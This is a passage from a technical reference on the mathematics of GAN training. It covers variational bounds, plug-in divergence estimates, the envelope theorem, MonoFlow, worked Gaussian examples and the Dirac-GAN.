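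The part of the claim about the G-step is true by construction, because the plug-in estimate is the loss that the G-step reduces. b-GAN reports measurements of how this estimate changes only for the G-step.

The two steps are guaranteed to oppose each other only on the variational bound, and only when the generator uses the minimax loss. The D-step then raises the bound and the G-step lowers it, provided the steps are small and the averages are exact. b-GAN's own G-step can raise the bound, as the D-step does. For example, with r̂ = (1.8, 0.9), shifting 0.05 of the generator's probability from A to B lowers the plug-in estimate from 0.16 to 0.15 but raises the bound from −0.07 to −0.01.

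### Comparison with expectation-maximisation

GAN training is alternating minimisation in the loose sense that each step lowers one network's loss while the other network stays fixed. Goodfellow explains that this is a game rather than an optimisation problem because each network's loss depends on the parameters of both, but each step changes only one network's parameters. No single function has to decrease during training, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither network can lower its own loss by changing its own parameters.

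Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with unobserved variables, also alternates between two steps, but both improve the same function. Gunawardana and Byrne (2005), in *Convergence Theorems for Generalized Alternating Minimization Procedures*, illustrate it with a coin that lands heads with unknown probability θ. Someone tosses it twice and reports only that the two results agreed. The unobserved part is whether they were both heads or both tails. Let w be the probability we assign to two heads. Both steps minimise

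F(w, θ) = w log(w/θ²) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − θ)²).

The E-step sets w to its best value for the current θ, which is θ²/(θ² + (1 − θ)²). The M-step sets θ to its best value for the current w, which is θ = w. Starting from w = θ = 0.4, F is 0.673. The first E-step lowers it to 0.654 and the first M-step to 0.617, and the next two steps lower it to 0.555 and 0.448. If this continues, θ goes to zero, where the coin always lands tails and agreement is certain.

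Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, justified incomplete steps by showing that the E-step and M-step improve the same function. An E-step can update the distribution of a single unobserved variable, because even a partial update improves that function. In their test on a mixture model, this converged faster than ordinary EM. GAN training also relies on incomplete steps, but it lacks this justification because its two steps move the bound in opposite directions. In the two-outcome example, with the Pearson divergence and an exact initial ratio, a G-step to (0.55, 0.45) lowers the bound from 0.020 to 0, and the next D-step raises it to 0.005.

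A shared function doesn't guarantee a good result either. Gunawardana and Byrne also consider the coin with w restricted to values between 0.4 and 0.6. Starting from θ = 0.4, the unrestricted E-step would set w to 0.308, but the restricted one has to set it to 0.4, and the M-step then leaves θ at 0.4. F never rises, yet the algorithm is stuck at a value of θ that gives the observation a probability of only 0.52.

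The usual GAN theorem assumes that the discriminator can be any function and is optimal for every generator. The game then reduces to minimising Jensen–Shannon divergence over the generator alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves this theorem and warns that it doesn't show that alternating training is stable in practice.

### Lowering a lower bound

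EM and GAN training also bound their objectives from opposite sides. In EM, the function F is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the observation, and a full E-step makes the two equal. If the M-step then lowers F, the negative log-probability falls by at least as much. The variational bound in GAN training lies below the divergence, so lowering it doesn't guarantee that the divergence falls.

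In *Improved generator objectives for GANs*, Poole, Alemi and colleagues (2016) objected to the minimax loss because a G-step can lower the bound by making it looser as well as by reducing the divergence. By the gap identity, a looser bound means a less accurate ratio estimate.

Shen (2022), in *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation*, derives the same objection for the original GAN, where the gap is twice the average KL divergence between the class probabilities of the optimal discriminator and those of the actual one. Shen's formula uses the discriminator that was optimal before the generator moved. The identity holds exactly only with the discriminator that is optimal afterwards, but the conclusion is the same.

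Suppose r̂ is exact for q = (0.5, 0.5) and then stays fixed at (1.2, 0.8). The Pearson bound is then 0.22 − 0.4a, where a is the probability that the generator produces A. The bound keeps falling as a increases, even past 0.6, the probability of A in the data.

| Generator q | True divergence | Bound with the old ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0 |
| (0.51, 0.49) | 0.0162 | 0.0160 | 0.0002 |
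| (0.55, 0.45) | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.0051 |
| (0.60, 0.40) | 0 | −0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| (0.70, 0.30) | 0.0238 | −0.0600 | 0.0838 |
| (0.90, 0.10) | 0.5000 | −0.1400 | 0.6400 |

At (0.70, 0.30) the bound is much lower than at the start, but the divergence is higher. So a G-step that lowers the bound can leave the generator worse off, as the objection correctly claims.

Loosening is a minor effect for short steps from a good estimate of the ratio. When r̂ is exact, the gap grows with the square of a small step, while the fall in divergence is roughly proportional to the step. For example, moving a from 0.50 to 0.51 reduces the divergence by 0.0038 and opens a gap of only 0.0002. A step five times as large opens a gap about 25 times as large. This reasoning does not apply if r̂ is already poor.

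Poole and colleagues add that minimising the lower bound slows convergence in practice. This is weak evidence that the bound loosens, because the minimax loss also has a vanishing gradient on poor samples, which would slow training even if the bound were exact.

Their alternative is close to b-GAN. They train an ordinary discriminator, convert its output into a ratio estimate, and train the generator on the plug-in estimate of a chosen f-divergence. The generator's f can differ from the discriminator's, in which case the two steps use different divergences. This avoids minimising a lower bound, but they acknowledge that with an imperfect discriminator the plug-in estimate is biased and is neither an upper nor a lower bound. In the table above, the Pearson plug-in estimate would be 0.02 in every row, because r̂ = 1.2 and r̂ = 0.8 are equally far from 1. It would therefore not reflect the improvement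 in the first four rows or the deterioration after that.

### Making both steps improve one function

*Dualing GANs* (Li, Schwing and colleagues, 2017) shows that the opposition can be removed entirely for discriminators whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features of x, with a penalty on large weights. The D-step finds the weights w that minimise the penalised classification loss, and the generator is meant to make that minimum as high as possible. In ordinary training, the generator instead raises the loss at the current w, which is only an upper bound on the minimum, so this is the loosening problem with the signs reversed.

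Because the D-step problem is convex, it has an equivalent dual problem, which maximises a different function g over new variables λ, one for each real and each generated example. For any λ, g is at most the minimum classification loss, and the best λ makes the two equal. The D-step now raises g by changing λ, and the G-step raises g by changing the generator. As in EM, both steps raise a lower bound on the quantity to be maximised, which here is the minimum classification loss.

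One term of g penalises the squared difference between a weighted sum of the real examples' features and a weighted sum of the generated examples' features. For fixed λ, the G-step therefore brings the two sums closer together, which resembles older methods that train a generator by matching averages. Li and colleagues could guarantee steady improvement when the real examples and random inputs stay fixed. Each new batch requires solving for λ again, but a standard solver takes negligible time for batches of about 100 examples.

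The guarantee doesn't extend to deep discriminators. For these, *Dualing GANs* linearizes the discriminator's score around the current parameters, limits the size of the step, and solves the dual of the resulting problem. Because the linear approximation changes at every iteration, g changes too, and improving one version of g may not improve the next.

Li and colleagues trained two models of the same architecture for up to 5,000 iterations, one with ordinary training and one with the dual objective. The ordinary training loss oscillated without a clear trend, while the dual objective rose steadily and tracked sample quality. The final samples were of similar quality, judged only by how they looked. The opposition between the two steps thus made progress harder to monitor in this case but did not clearly harm the result.

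### The discriminator as a source of information

The same algorithm can also be read as cooperative, and Goodfellow's comparison of the discriminator to a teacher rests on this reading. Shen describes the two networks as collaborating. On this account, training aims to reduce a chosen divergence, and the discriminator is needed only because the generator's density is unknown. Poole and colleagues give a more general description, in which one system finds a statistic that compares the model with the data and the other uses that statistic to bring the model closer to the data.

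Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan explicitly give the two tasks separate losses, a ratio loss and a generative loss. Either can be replaced without changing the other, so the generator's loss does not have to be the negative of the discriminator's loss.

*Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* (2026) takes a similar view for a broad class of GAN objectives. Suppose the discriminator maximises E_p[φ(D)] + E_q[ψ(D)]. At the best value of D for a given x, pφ'(D) + qψ'(D) = 0, which gives

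r̂ = −ψ'(D)/φ'(D).

For the original GAN, φ(D) = log D and ψ(D) = log(1 − D), so the formula gives the odds, D/(1 − D). In the G-step, the generator uses the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to the generated example as a direction for matching the distributions.

The cooperative and adversarial readings are compatible because they concern different quantities. A D-step doesn't change q, so it cannot raise D_f(p||q) or undo an improvement in the generator. In the two-outcome example, refitting the discriminator after the move to (0.55, 0.45) raises the bound from 0 to 0.005 and updates the ratio estimate for the next G-step, but the divergence stays at 0.005.

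Goodfellow remarked in his tutorial that the cooperative view had not yet led to any change in the mathematics. It does explain why an accurate discriminator is desirable, since a better ratio estimate gives the generator a better approximation to the gradient of the divergence. However, Shen points out that with the minimax loss, a discriminator that separates real from generated examples almost perfectly leaves the generator with almost no gradient, while a weaker one provides a usable gradient for the wrong objective.

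## Derivation: which way a fixed ratio estimate moves the generator

Even with an exact ratio estimate, the generator gets the gradient of the divergence only if its loss uses the estimate correctly. During a G-step, r̂ stays fixed while the true ratio changes. Keeping r̂ fixed does not change the gradient of the minimax loss at the start of the step, but with the plug-in loss, E_q[f(r̂)], it can reverse the direction in which samples move.

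### Two gradients

Let θ stand for the generator's parameters, q_θ for its density and x = G_θ(z) for a generated example. The f-divergence is

D_f(p||q_θ) = E_z[f(r_θ(G_θ(z)))], where r_θ(x) = p(x)/q_θ(x).

The parameters appear here twice. A change in θ moves each sample to a point where the ratio has a different value, and it also changes the ratio at every point, because q_θ is the denominator. The chain rule gives one term for each effect:

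full gradient = E_z[f'(r)(∇r · ∂x/∂θ + ∂r/∂θ)],

where ∇r is the slope of the ratio with respect to x. A ratio network takes x as its input and knows nothing of θ, so backpropagation through it produces only the first term:

fixed-ratio gradient = E_z[f'(r̂) ∇r̂ · ∂x/∂θ].

Yi, Zhu and Liu (2023), in *MonoFlow*, use this difference to criticise the usual account of GANs, in which the discriminator estimates a divergence and the generator minimises it. They argue that the estimated divergence is no longer a cost function of θ once r̂ replaces r. They make a similar point about the variational bound, E_p[T] − E_q[f*(T)]. With T fixed, the first term does not depend on the generator, so the G-step lowers only the second. In the divergence itself, T changes with θ in both terms. They contrast GANs with variational inference, which fits distributions whose density has a known formula and lets one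 differentiate through both appearances of θ.

Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues had already objected in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) that the generator's update treats the discriminator as a constant, although the optimal discriminator depends on the generator. They concluded that alternating training changes the loss the generator minimises, so it need not be the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Wasserstein distance that the textbook analysis gives.

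### The envelope theorem

For the minimax loss with an exact ratio, the discarded terms add up to zero. Write the variational bound as B(θ, r̂). Its maximum over r̂ is the divergence, and the maximum lies at r̂ = r_θ. Differentiating that maximum gives

dD_f/dθ = ∂B/∂θ + (∂B/∂r̂)(dr_θ/dθ), evaluated at r̂ = r_θ.

The second term contains everything the G-step leaves out. It vanishes because B is at its maximum in r̂, where a small change in r̂ has no first-order effect. By this argument, known as the envelope theorem, the gradient of the divergence equals the gradient of the bound with r̂ fixed, which is the gradient of the minimax loss. Plotting the bound and the divergence against θ gives the same result. With r̂ fixed, the bound never rises above the divergence and touches it at the current θ, so the two curves, being smooth, have the same slope there. In the earlier two-outcome table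 for the Pearson divergence, both slopes are −0.4 at the starting generator.

The theorem also shows why the G-step can omit the first term, E_p[T]. When the optimal T changes with θ, it changes E_p[T] and E_q[f*(T)] by equal amounts, which cancel in the bound. Ignoring the change in only one term would give the wrong gradient, but a G-step ignores it in both.

*Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (Shannon, 2020) derives this result for every f-divergence whose f is smooth and strictly convex. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) calls it the gradient matching property. For the original GAN, *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) also holds the discriminator fixed at its optimum for the current generator and obtains the gradient of twice the Jensen–Shannon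 divergence. Yi and Liu, two of the three MonoFlow authors, later proved the general result in *Bridging the Gap Between Variational Inference and Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2023), showing that the minimax form with a fixed exact ratio gives an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. The original criticism is therefore too strong for the minimax loss, though it remains correct for the plug-in loss.

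### Where the theorem stops helping

The gradient of the bound equals the gradient of the divergence only at the generator for which r̂ is exact. In the two-outcome table, when the generator matches the data, the divergence has slope zero but the bound has slope −0.4.

An approximate density ratio gives a less reliable estimate of the divergence's gradient than of its value. When r̂ has a small error, the gap between the divergence and the bound grows with the square of that error, while the error in the generator's gradient grows in proportion to r̂'s error and also depends on the slope of r̂'s error. For example, an error of 0.01 × sin(100x) in the ratio never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 1. A discriminator can therefore come close to the optimal value of its objective and still move samples in poor directions. Shannon and colleagues describe f-GAN training as approximate divergence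 minimisation because the discriminator is always somewhat suboptimal in practice.

If p and q do not overlap, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum of log 2 when the generator changes slightly, so the divergence's gradient is zero. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the minimax gradient then tends to zero as the discriminator approaches a perfect one in both value and slope. This limit matches the zero gradient that the envelope theorem gives, and it explains the vanishing gradient that Shen described.

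Franceschi and colleagues' strongest argument concerns finite data. They treat the real and generated examples as two finite sets with no points in common, for which the Jensen–Shannon divergence is constant, so its gradient is zero. Yet generators trained on finite data do learn. Their explanation is that the discriminator's loss determines its values only at the training examples, whereas the G-step depends on its slope there. Infinitely many discriminators have the same loss but different slopes, and the network's architecture and training determine which one the G-step uses. The envelope theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that p and q have densities with a well-defined ratio.

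Franceschi and colleagues analysed extremely wide discriminators, whose training can be described with a fixed kernel, a function that measures how strongly an update at one point affects the output at another. If the discriminator's objective is the difference between its average outputs on real and generated examples, it starts from zero before every generator step, and the samples can move independently, then the samples follow the gradient of the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions computed from the kernel. For the least-squares GAN and other common losses, they left open which loss the generator implicitly minimises.

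### The term missing from the plug-in loss

To see why the plug-in loss has no such guarantee, suppose a change in the generator alters its density by a small amount δq(x). The divergence then changes by

∫ δq(x) [f(r(x)) − r(x)f'(r(x))] dx.

The f(r) term accounts for probability moving between points with different ratios. The −rf'(r) term accounts for the change in the ratio itself, since adding probability at x lowers r(x). The minimax loss equals E_q[f(r̂) − r̂f'(r̂)], which has both terms, while the plug-in loss has only the first.

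For the Pearson divergence, gradient descent on the true divergence moves a sample along r∇r, if samples can move independently. Gradient descent on the plug-in loss, with the exact ratio, moves it along (1 − r)∇r. The two updates are equal at r = ½, but at r = 0.99 the plug-in update is about a hundredth of the correct size, and above r = 1 it points the opposite way. When the generator is close to the data, r is near 1, so the plug-in gradient is almost entirely wrong even though an exact r̂ gives the correct value of the divergence.

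Reverse KL is an exception when written with f(r) = −log r, because rf'(r) is then −1 everywhere and a constant contributes nothing to the gradient. Yi and Liu trace this special case to an estimator that Roeder and colleagues introduced for variational inference in 2017. The exception disappears with the form b-GAN uses, f(r) = −log r + r − 1, because the extra r adds ∇r̂ to the gradient of the plug-in loss when r̂ is fixed. The minimax loss changes only by a constant, so its gradient is the same for both forms.

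### The sign rule

Gradient descent on E_q[f(r̂)] moves each sample in the direction

−f'(r̂)∇r̂,

apart from the constraint that all samples share the generator's parameters. Since ∇r̂ points towards higher ratios, the sample moves that way only where f'(r̂) is negative. For a strictly convex f with f'(1) = 0, as b-GAN requires, this means only where r̂ is below 1. Where r̂ is above 1, the generator produces too few examples, and the plug-in loss moves the existing ones towards lower ratios.

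When f is strictly convex, both f-GAN generator losses move samples towards higher r̂ everywhere, without this change of sign. The minimax loss moves samples along r̂f''(r̂)∇r̂, the non-saturating loss, −E_q[f'(r̂)], moves them along f''(r̂)∇r̂, and both coefficients of ∇r̂ are positive. Uehara and colleagues computed these derivatives and attributed part of the non-saturating loss's advantage to the extra factor r̂ in the minimax gradient, which weakens that gradient on poor samples.

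However, they regarded the change of sign in their loss as an advantage, arguing that it pulls the ratio towards 1 from both sides and so prevents the generator from producing the same points repeatedly. This confuses the ratio at a sample with the ratio at a place. Moving a sample from a place with r = 2 to one with r = 1 lowers the ratio at that sample, but the first place now has even fewer generated examples, so its true ratio rises.

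They also expected r̂ to be below 1 on generated samples for most of training, in which case the change of sign would rarely matter. That is plausible early on, when almost no generated samples fall where the ratio is high. It can't stay true as the generator improves, because the true ratio averages 1 under q. If some generated samples have ratios below 1, others must have ratios above 1.

Refitting r̂ after every G-step does not repair the plug-in loss. Suppose the ratio is always exact and each sample can move freely. Following the plug-in loss then changes the divergence at the rate

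E_q[r f'(r) f''(r) |∇r|²].

Samples with r below 1 contribute a decrease in the divergence, and samples with r above 1 contribute an increase. The total change can have either sign, so the divergence may increase even with a perfect discriminator.

### MonoFlow

Yi, Zhu and Liu did not stop at criticism. Their alternative account drops the requirement that the generator's loss should estimate a divergence, and asks instead how each loss makes samples move. Imagine the generator's output as a cloud of particles that can each move independently. In MonoFlow, a particle at x has velocity

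v(x) = ∇h(log r(x)) = h'(log r(x)) ∇log r(x),

where h is any strictly increasing function and r is the ratio for the cloud as it is at that instant. All such flows point in the same direction at each point and differ only in speed.

Their first theorem concerns the reverse KL divergence, KL(q||p). Moving the particles with velocity v changes it at the rate E_q[∇log(q/p) · v]. Since ∇log(q/p) is −∇log r, this rate is

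−E_q[h'(log r)|∇log r|²],

which is never positive. Reverse KL therefore falls for every increasing h until log r has no slope, which happens when q = p.

The theorem also states that q eventually reaches p. Its proof infers this from the fall in KL, but a falling quantity can level off above zero, so a complete proof would need further conditions on p and h. In practice, the flow can also be very slow when the data have two peaks with almost nothing in between. Suppose each peak should hold half of the probability, and the generator gives both the right shape but puts 90% in one and 10% in the other. The ratio is then about 0.56 throughout the first peak and 5 throughout the second. Its slope is nearly zero wherever there are particles, so they hardly move. Yi and colleagues don't study how fast the flow converges.

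The second theorem shows that steepest descent on an f-divergence is one of these flows. Steepest descent here means the fastest decrease for a given average squared speed of the particles. The velocity is r²f''(r)∇log r, the same as for the minimax loss, since r∇log r = ∇r. Conversely, every increasing h corresponds to an f-divergence with

f''(r) = h'(log r)/r².

This allows losses not derived from a divergence. One example from Yi and colleagues is the inverse hyperbolic sine of log r, whose slope stays well above zero except where the ratio is extreme. Like Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, they conclude that the two networks don't need to share an objective, and they add that GAN training may be less adversarial than usually thought.

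The method extends from particles to a neural network by moving each generated example a small step along v, then taking one gradient step that brings the generator's outputs closer to the moved examples. This update is an ordinary G-step on −E_z[h(log r̂(G(z)))]. But the generator's outputs share parameters, so they cannot move independently, and the first theorem no longer applies. With an exact ratio and very small steps, the generator follows the gradient of the f-divergence that corresponds to h, so that divergence still falls. Reverse KL might rise, because its gradient with respect to the shared parameters can point in a different direction. Franceschi and colleagues similarly conclude that the implicit losses in their analysis decrease even when the generated samples influence one another.

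An exact ratio at every instant is an even stronger assumption. In practice, Yi and colleagues rely on small generator moves and a few discriminator updates to keep r̂ close enough to the true ratio, but their theorems do not establish how close it must be.

### Which divergence each loss follows

The correspondence between h and f shows which divergence a generator loss reduces when r̂ is exact. In the table, m = (p + q)/2, and the weight is the factor that multiplies ∇log r in the direction each sample moves.

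| Generator loss | Weight | Divergence with the same gradient |
|---|---|---|
| E_q[log(1 − D)], minimax | r/(1 + r) | 2 × Jensen–Shannon |
| −E_q[log D], non-saturating | 1/(1 + r) | 2 KL(m‖p) |
| Sum of the two losses above | 1 | Reverse KL |
| f-GAN minimax loss for KL | r | KL |
| f-GAN minimax loss for Pearson | r² | Pearson |
| b-GAN plug-in loss for Pearson | r(1 − r) | None, because the weight changes sign |

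The sum gives reverse KL because log(1 − D) − log D equals −log r̂. *Probability Functional Descent* (2019) derives this combined loss from a general descent method for functions of a probability distribution, and credits Huszár, as well as Arjovsky and Bottou, with recognising the connection earlier.

Arjovsky and Bottou found that the non-saturating loss gives the generator the gradient of reverse KL minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They worried that the minus sign pushed the two distributions apart. Shannon and colleagues resolved this concern by rewriting the difference as 2 KL(m‖p), which is never negative and is zero only when q = p. Up to a constant factor, this is what they call the softened reverse KL. It penalises implausible samples without limit, but its penalty for missing a peak is bounded.

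Poole and colleagues had proposed another divergence for the same loss. They looked for an f whose plug-in estimate equals −E_q[log D] up to a constant. This matches the value of the loss, but Shannon and colleagues pointed out that it doesn't match the gradient, because r also depends on the generator.

These results qualify Goodfellow and colleagues' observation that the non-saturating loss leaves the fixed point of training unchanged. The observation holds if the generator can match the data exactly, since every divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. A generator too simple to match the data can end up at different parameters under the minimax and non-saturating losses, because it minimises a different divergence under each. In the KL version of f-GAN, for example, replacing the minimax loss with −E_q[T] changes the weight from r to 1, which replaces mode-covering KL with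 mode-seeking reverse KL.

### The difference of two scores

Since log r = log p − log q, the direction shared by all these losses is

∇log r(x) = ∇log p(x) − ∇log q(x) = s_p(x) − s_q(x),

the score of the data minus the score of the generator. The first score points towards places where data are more concentrated. The second points towards places where the generator's own output is more concentrated, and the minus sign moves samples away from them. Without the second score, every sample would climb to the nearest peak of p and the output would lose its variety.

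A constant factor in r̂ also has no effect on the slope of log r̂. If r̂ is twice the true ratio everywhere, perhaps because the two batches differed in size, the increasing losses in the table still move samples in the right direction, although the weights may change. The b-GAN plug-in loss would change sign in the wrong place, at a true ratio of ½.

In *Self-Adversarial One Step Generation via Condition Shifting*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) write both original GAN gradients in this form, with weight D for the minimax loss and 1 − D for the non-saturating loss. They attribute vanishing gradients to weights that approach zero on highly realistic samples. This explanation fits the non-saturating weight, but the minimax weight approaches zero on samples that the discriminator confidently rejects. Their method uses a constant weight of 1 and needs no discriminator.

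One can also estimate the two scores directly. Distribution matching distillation, which turns a slow diffusion model into a fast generator, takes the score of the target distribution from the diffusion model and trains a second network to estimate the score of the generator's output. It compares the two scores on samples with added noise. *Intrinsic Distribution Matching* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the second estimate has to keep up with the generator as it changes, so it can go out of date just as a ratio estimate does.

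They also split the score difference into two parts. The first is the difference between the scores of two Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the two distributions. The second contains all remaining differences in shape. When the means and covariances agree, the first part is zero, and so is a distance such as FID computed in the same space. The second part can still move samples, so the generator can still be far from the data.

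## Cases that can be solved by hand

An example with two normal distributions can show how a G-step follows the slope of the ratio estimate. The two-outcome example cannot, because a generated A cannot move gradually towards B. Let the data follow p = N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The generator adds a number m to a standard normal draw z, so q = N(m, 1), and the generator is perfect when m = 0. The calculation is original to this reference and needs only one formula: the average of e^(ax) under N(m, 1) is e^(am + a²/2).

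### One old ratio, three losses

The true ratio is r(x) = exp(m²/2 − mx). Suppose a D-step fits it exactly at m = 1, giving r̂(x) = exp(0.5 − x), and the generator then moves while r̂ stays fixed. For the Pearson divergence,

true divergence = ½(e^(m²) − 1)

variational bound = e − ½ − ½e^(3−2m)

plug-in estimate = ½e^(3−2m) − e^(1−m) + ½.

| Generator mean m | True divergence | Bound with the old ratio | Plug-in estimate with the old ratio |
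|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect) | 0 | −7.824 | 7.824 |
| 0.9 | 0.624 | 0.558 | 1.055 |
| 1 (ratio exact) | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| 1.1 | 1.177 | 1.106 | 0.708 |
| 2 | 26.799 | 2.034 | 0.316 |

Moving m from 1 to 0.9 lowers the bound from 0.859 to 0.558, and refitting the ratio raises it to the true value, 0.624. So 0.235 of the 0.301 fall came from the generator improving, and the other 0.066, about a fifth, came from the bound loosening.

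As m falls from 1, the slope of the bound becomes inaccurate faster than its value. At m = 1 the bound and the divergence both have slope 2.72, as the envelope theorem requires. At m = 0.9 the bound has slope 3.32 and the divergence has slope 2.02. At m = 0, where the generator is perfect and the divergence has slope zero, the bound has slope 20.1. A generator that kept following the old ratio would move past the data at increasing speed.

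The error is much smaller for the loss −log r̂, which corresponds to reverse KL. Its average is m − 0.5, with slope 1 everywhere, while the true reverse KL is m²/2, with slope m. At m = 0.9 the two slopes are 1 and 0.9, an error of 11%, compared with 64% for the Pearson bound. The Pearson error is larger because the Pearson minimax loss weights each sample by r̂², which grows quickly as the samples move towards the data. But the slope of −log r̂ is still 1 at m = 0, so this loss also moves the generator past the data unless a D-step updates r̂ first.

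### The plug-in loss moves the generator away from the data

b-GAN's G-step lowers the plug-in estimate, whose slope at m = 1 is 1 − e = −1.72. Gradient descent therefore increases m. With r̂ fixed, the loss is lowest at m = 2, where the true divergence is about 31 times its starting value.

A minority of the samples causes this. At m = 1 the ratio is above 1 for x below 0.5, which covers 31% of the generated samples. By the sign rule, these samples move towards lower ratios, away from the data, and the other 69% move towards the data. The push on a sample is r̂(r̂ − 1), and its size is at most 0.25 towards the data but unbounded away from the data. At x = −1, for example, it is 15.6. Averaged over all samples, the 31% contribute 1.85 away from the data and the 69% contribute 0.13 towards the data.

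Refitting the ratio does not help. If r̂ is exact before every small step, the slope of the plug-in loss is −m(e^(m²) − 1), so the generator moves away from the data unless it starts at m = 0. Yi and colleagues saw the same failure when they trained a two-dimensional Gaussian generator with a fixed ratio. The generator reached the target with −log r̂ but not with the chi-squared plug-in loss.

Uehara and colleagues describe a pattern in which the D-step raises the plug-in estimate and the G-step lowers it. Of the two possible moves, only the one that makes the generator worse fits this pattern. When m goes from 1 to 1.1, the generator gets worse, the estimate falls from 0.859 to 0.708, and refitting raises it to 1.177. When m goes from 1 to 0.9, the generator improves, but the estimate rises from 0.859 to 1.055 and refitting lowers it to 0.624. A plug-in estimate that falls at every G-step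 is therefore not evidence that the generator is approaching the data.

Yet b-GAN learned to produce images. Its loss has the right sign wherever r̂ is below 1, and early in training that can be true of every sample in a batch. At m = 5, only 0.6% of generated samples have a ratio above 1, so about two in three batches of 64 contain none, and every sample in them moves the right way. In the other batches, at least one sample moves the wrong way and may outweigh the rest, but these batches become rarer with distance, falling to about one in 70 at m = 7. The exact average still points away from the data, but at m = 5 this is mainly due to samples around x = −5, which are ten standard deviations from the generator's mean and will in practice never appear in a batch. Most of the gradients in the right direction are tiny, because the ratio at the generator's mean, x = 5, is about 0.000004. However,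 b-GAN used Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, observe that such rescaling makes a GAN generator largely insensitive to the absolute size of its gradient.

b-GAN's cap on the ratio also weakens the wrong push. Under the Pearson loss, the best estimate that cannot exceed 2 equals r where r is below 2 and stays at 2 elsewhere. Where it is constant it has no slope, so it doesn't move the samples there. If a D-step refits this capped estimate after every small G-step, a generator starting at m = 2 moves towards the data but stops at about m = 0.95. One starting at m = 0.5 moves outwards to the same place. With a cap of 5, the average push points away from the data at every distance. Uehara and colleagues report that b-GAN also worked with a cap of 5, so the cap cannot be the whole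 explanation. Errors in the learned ratio may well have helped, since an estimate that is too low on generated samples gives the loss the right sign more often.

### Distributions that do not overlap

If both bell curves are narrowed to a standard deviation of 0.1 and their means stay at 0 and 1, the KL divergence rises from 0.5 to 50. At x = 1, a typical generated sample, log r is −50 and its slope is −100. The exact discriminator outputs D ≈ 2 × 10⁻²² there. The minimax gradient is this slope multiplied by D, so it nearly vanishes. The non-saturating gradient multiplies the slope by 1 − D instead and keeps nearly all of it. Narrowing the curves further makes the minimax gradient smaller and the non-saturating gradient larger.

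Arjovsky and Bottou studied the limit of this process and proved that the outputs of a standard neural-network generator lie on a countable collection of surfaces with no more dimensions than z, which usually has far fewer than an image. Natural images probably also lie close to a low-dimensional surface. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any stretch, just as two curves drawn at random in a plane cross at isolated points, so the places where they meet carry no probability. A discriminator can therefore output exactly 1 on the data and 0 on the generated examples, and be constant around almost every point of both. Both KL divergences are then infinite and the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum, however close together the surfaces lie.

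The minimax gradient vanishes as the discriminator approaches a perfect one. If the discriminator differs from the perfect one by less than ε in value and slope combined, the gradient's magnitude is less than Mε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the generated examples change with the generator's parameters.

To test this, they trained a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, for 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the training data). They then froze each generator and trained a discriminator from scratch against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the 25-epoch generator, whose samples looked good. As the discriminator trained, the minimax gradient shrank quickly, in one case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 iterations.

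The experiment clearly shows vanishing gradients, but it is weaker evidence that the distributions do not overlap. Distributions that overlap very slightly can produce the same results. The narrow bell curves above, for example, have positive density everywhere, yet the best classifier misclassifies only about one sample in 3.5 million. A flexible discriminator can also memorise a finite set of real images.

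For the non-saturating loss, the gradient through D is −∇D/D, and both ∇D and D approach zero near a perfect discriminator. Arjovsky and Bottou modelled the errors in D and ∇D as independent Gaussian noise. The gradient then follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. They conceded that independence is too strong an assumption. The noise model also allows D to be negative, which is impossible for this kind of discriminator. Their measurements are more convincing. As the new discriminator trained, the non-saturating gradients grew and became noisier, and updates using them visibly damaged the samples. The exception was a generator that had already converged.

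Arjovsky and Bottou's remedy was to add noise to the real and generated examples before passing them to the discriminator. The noisy distributions overlap everywhere, so their ratio is finite. If the data are a single point at 0, the generator produces a single point at 1, and the noise has standard deviation 1, the result is the pair of bell curves at the start of this section. The generator's gradient must also pass through the noisy examples. Otherwise the generator is trained on a thin surface that has no weight in the discriminator's objective, and it can exploit the discriminator's errors there. If both steps use noisy examples and the discriminator is exact, the minimax gradient equals the gradient of twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the noisy distributions. Arjovsky and Bottou also bounded the Wasserstein distance between the original distributions by 2√V + 2C√JS, where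 V is the variance of the noise, JS is the divergence between the noisy distributions and C is the diameter of a ball that contains both. Matching the noisy distributions therefore brings the original ones close if the noise is small.

### The Dirac-GAN

Without the noise, the two single points form the simplest GAN with no overlap. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, called it the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. The data are always 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator's ratio estimate is log r̂(x) = wx. Each network has one parameter, and the solution is θ = w = 0. With the minimax loss and learning rate h, the updates are

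D-step: w ← w − hθσ(wθ)

G-step: θ ← θ + hwσ(wθ),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the usual sigmoid, about ½ near the solution.

If θ starts positive and w starts at 0, the D-steps make w negative, so the estimated ratio falls from left to right, and the G-steps move θ down towards the data. w keeps becoming more negative until θ reaches 0, where the slope is steepest and carries the generator past the data. Only then do the D-steps begin to make the slope less steep, and the same sequence follows on the other side. With infinitely small steps, θ² + w² stays constant, so (θ, w) moves around a circle forever.

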